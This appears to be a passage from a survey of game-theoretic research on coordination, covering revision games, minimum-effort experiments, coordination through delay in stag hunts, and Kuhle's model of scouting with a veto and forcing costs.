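Suppose two players have prepared a and the third has prepared b. If the third revises next, everyone can get 1. But if one of the first two revises next and switches to b, that player secures 0 and the other is left with −1, since all three choosing b also gives −1. Each of the two who prepared a therefore prefers to switch before the other does. Staying with a would bring 1, 0 or −1 with equal probability if somebody revises. Because there is also a risk that nobody does, staying is worth slightly less than the 0 from switching, and a longer phase does not solve this problem.

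The minimum-effort game does not meet the condition either. With the payoffs used by Van Huyck and colleagues, K is 2, which is too high for any group of three or more. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and this game lacks the trap in the three-player example. Suppose two of three members have prepared effort 7 and the third effort 1. Either of the first two can guarantee 70 by dropping to 1. A member who stays at 7 has a one-third chance of earning 130, because the third member may revise next and join. If the other high-effort member drops out instead, the one who stayed can usually drop to 1 later and still earn 70. With plenty of time left, staying is worth at least about 90. In a group of 15 with only one member at effort 1, the same calculation gives about 74, so staying is only slightly better than dropping, and the phase must be longer.

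Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested gradual commitment in a laboratory minimum-effort game. Before playing, subjects could communicate their plans, which gradually became binding because chances to revise them came at random. In theory, this leaves only the efficient outcome. In the experiment, it significantly raised payoffs and achieved higher efficiency than several forms of non-binding communication. Non-binding communication is a demanding benchmark because Blume and Ortmann had found that non-binding messages already help groups in this game. The experiment is the most direct evidence that partial commitment helps more than communication alone.

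Coordination also depends on how much of the group each member can see. In Deck and Nikiforakis's *Perfect and Imperfect Real-Time Monitoring in a Minimum-Effort Game*, subjects could watch others' choices in real time. Almost all groups reached the best outcome when everyone could see everyone else. When subjects were arranged in a circle and saw only their immediate neighbors, they did no better than groups without real-time monitoring. Deck and Nikiforakis attribute this to uncertainty about what others know. In a minimum-effort game, one unseen member can lower everyone's payoff by choosing low effort, so seeing only part of the group provides little reassurance.

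### Waiting instead of taking the safe option

In a revision game, either action can become final. *Coordination via delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2023) studies a simpler arrangement in which only the safe action is irreversible. In a bank run, for example, a depositor who withdraws money is unlikely to return it while the bank is in trouble, but one who leaves it there can still withdraw later.

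Consider a stag hunt that pays 4 each if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare, and nothing for hunting stag alone. In the first period, each player either takes hare for good or waits at no cost. Those who wait learn whether the other has taken hare, and then make their choice. The first player's payoffs from three possible plans are:

| | Partner takes hare at once | Partner waits, then hunts stag if nobody has taken hare |
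|---|---|---|
| Take hare at once | 3 | 3 |
| Wait, then take hare regardless | 3 | 3 |
| Wait, then hunt stag if nobody has taken hare | 3 | 4 |

The first two plans always earn the player 3. But waiting and then taking hare can hurt a partner who takes the wait as a sign that the player will hunt stag, and so hunts stag alone. Jin and colleagues assume that players avoid harming others when they can do so without lowering their own payoff. Under this assumption, a player who wants hare takes it at once, so anyone who waits must intend to hunt stag. Once players can rely on this, waiting never earns less than taking hare at once and sometimes earns more, so both wait and then hunt stag.

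This reasoning is forward induction, which also made silence informative in the experiments with costly messages. It requires players to rule out bad plans in several steps. Equilibrium analysis alone does not guarantee the result, because it is still an equilibrium for both players to wait and then take hare. If each expects the other to do this, neither gains by hunting stag.

Jin and colleagues ran an experiment in which groups of four played a minimum-effort game with two effort levels. Adding the option to wait significantly increased the share of groups in which all four chose high effort, both when groups stayed together and when the experimenters reshuffled them at random. Subjects had to state a plan for both possible signals, and the vast majority planned to wait and then choose high effort only if nobody had taken the safe option.

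The assumption about harmless kindness also fitted the choices of over 90% of subjects in the reshuffled groups in a separate task. Those who made such choices, and who expected others to do the same, were more likely to choose the predicted plan. The benefits of waiting persisted when Jin and colleagues worded the signal differently or told subjects more about what had happened in the first period.

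Waiting can help because taking the safe option early is final. If players could reverse it, an early choice would only be a nonbinding message about their intentions. The arrangement also needs a safe option that players can take early, whereas a deal can be used in games without one.

### Scouting and the power to call off the hunt

Kuhle models two hunters who prepare for a hunt with no deadline and no commitment. Each sees noisy signals of the other's preparations, and either can call off the hunt. If one does, both prepare again, and each delay slightly reduces the value of the eventual payoff.

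In a revision game, a player can follow a partner who has prepared stag because the partner may be unable to change in time. Kuhle's hunters can always change, so neither can lead by preparing stag first. Instead, the veto protects them by letting each player prepare stag repeatedly and go ahead only when the partner seems to have done the same.

This screening pays off if a partner who normally hunts hare occasionally prepares stag by mistake. Suppose that hunting stag together pays 4, hunting hare together pays 2.9, and a mismatch pays 3 to the hare hunter and 0.1 to the stag hunter. Hunting hare with such a partner is worth about 2.9. The value of screening depends on how often the partner errs, how accurate the signals are, and how much of the payoff survives each delay:

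| Signal accuracy, and share of the payoff kept after each delay | Partner errs 1% of the time | Partner errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.37 | 2.91 |
| 99.9% | 3.35 | 3.86 |
| 99.99% | 3.92 | 3.99 |

Where screening is worth more than 2.9, a player would rather prepare stag than hunt hare, so always hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. These conditions are hard to meet when errors are rare. With 99.9% accuracy and a 1% error rate, a screening player would need about 91 attempts on average before a hunt went ahead. Few real partners would tolerate so many false starts, but in theory the possibility of screening this way is enough to rule out that equilibrium.

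Kuhle extends the argument to errors by both players, who still call off the hunt if the partner seems to have prepared hare. In every equilibrium, both players then end up hunting stag at least some minimum share of the time. In the example with 1% errors, that minimum is 34% when accuracy and patience are both 99.9%, and 92% when they are both 99.99%. Stag is much less sensitive to errors than hare. When both players expect to hunt stag, either would keep preparing it even if the partner mistakenly prepared hare up to a quarter of the time.

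The result depends on the veto. If either player can force the hunt to go ahead without a penalty, hunting hare becomes an equilibrium again, however accurate the signals are. A hare hunter gains from forcing a mismatch, because it yields 3 now, while starting again would probably yield 2.9 later. A player who prepares stag and hopes to screen the partner then gets only 0.1. Restoring the original result requires a large enough penalty for forcing, and Kuhle proves that one above the hare hunter's payoff from a mismatch is enough.

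The veto protects players much as a unanimity rule protects those who sign a deal. However, scouting may take many rounds of preparation, while a unanimity rule needs only one successful round of signing.

At lower costs of forcing, hunting hare can remain an equilibrium, as in Kuhle's example, which uses the payoffs above with a forcing cost of 0.01, errors of 1%, and accuracy and patience of 99%. At those values screening is worth only 1.37, so hunting hare would remain an equilibrium even with the veto intact, and the example doesn't isolate the effect of forcing. Forcing also matters less when a mismatch is bad for both players. If the hare hunter earned only 0.1 from a mismatch, neither player would want to force one as long as errors were rare and delays reduced payoffs only slightly.
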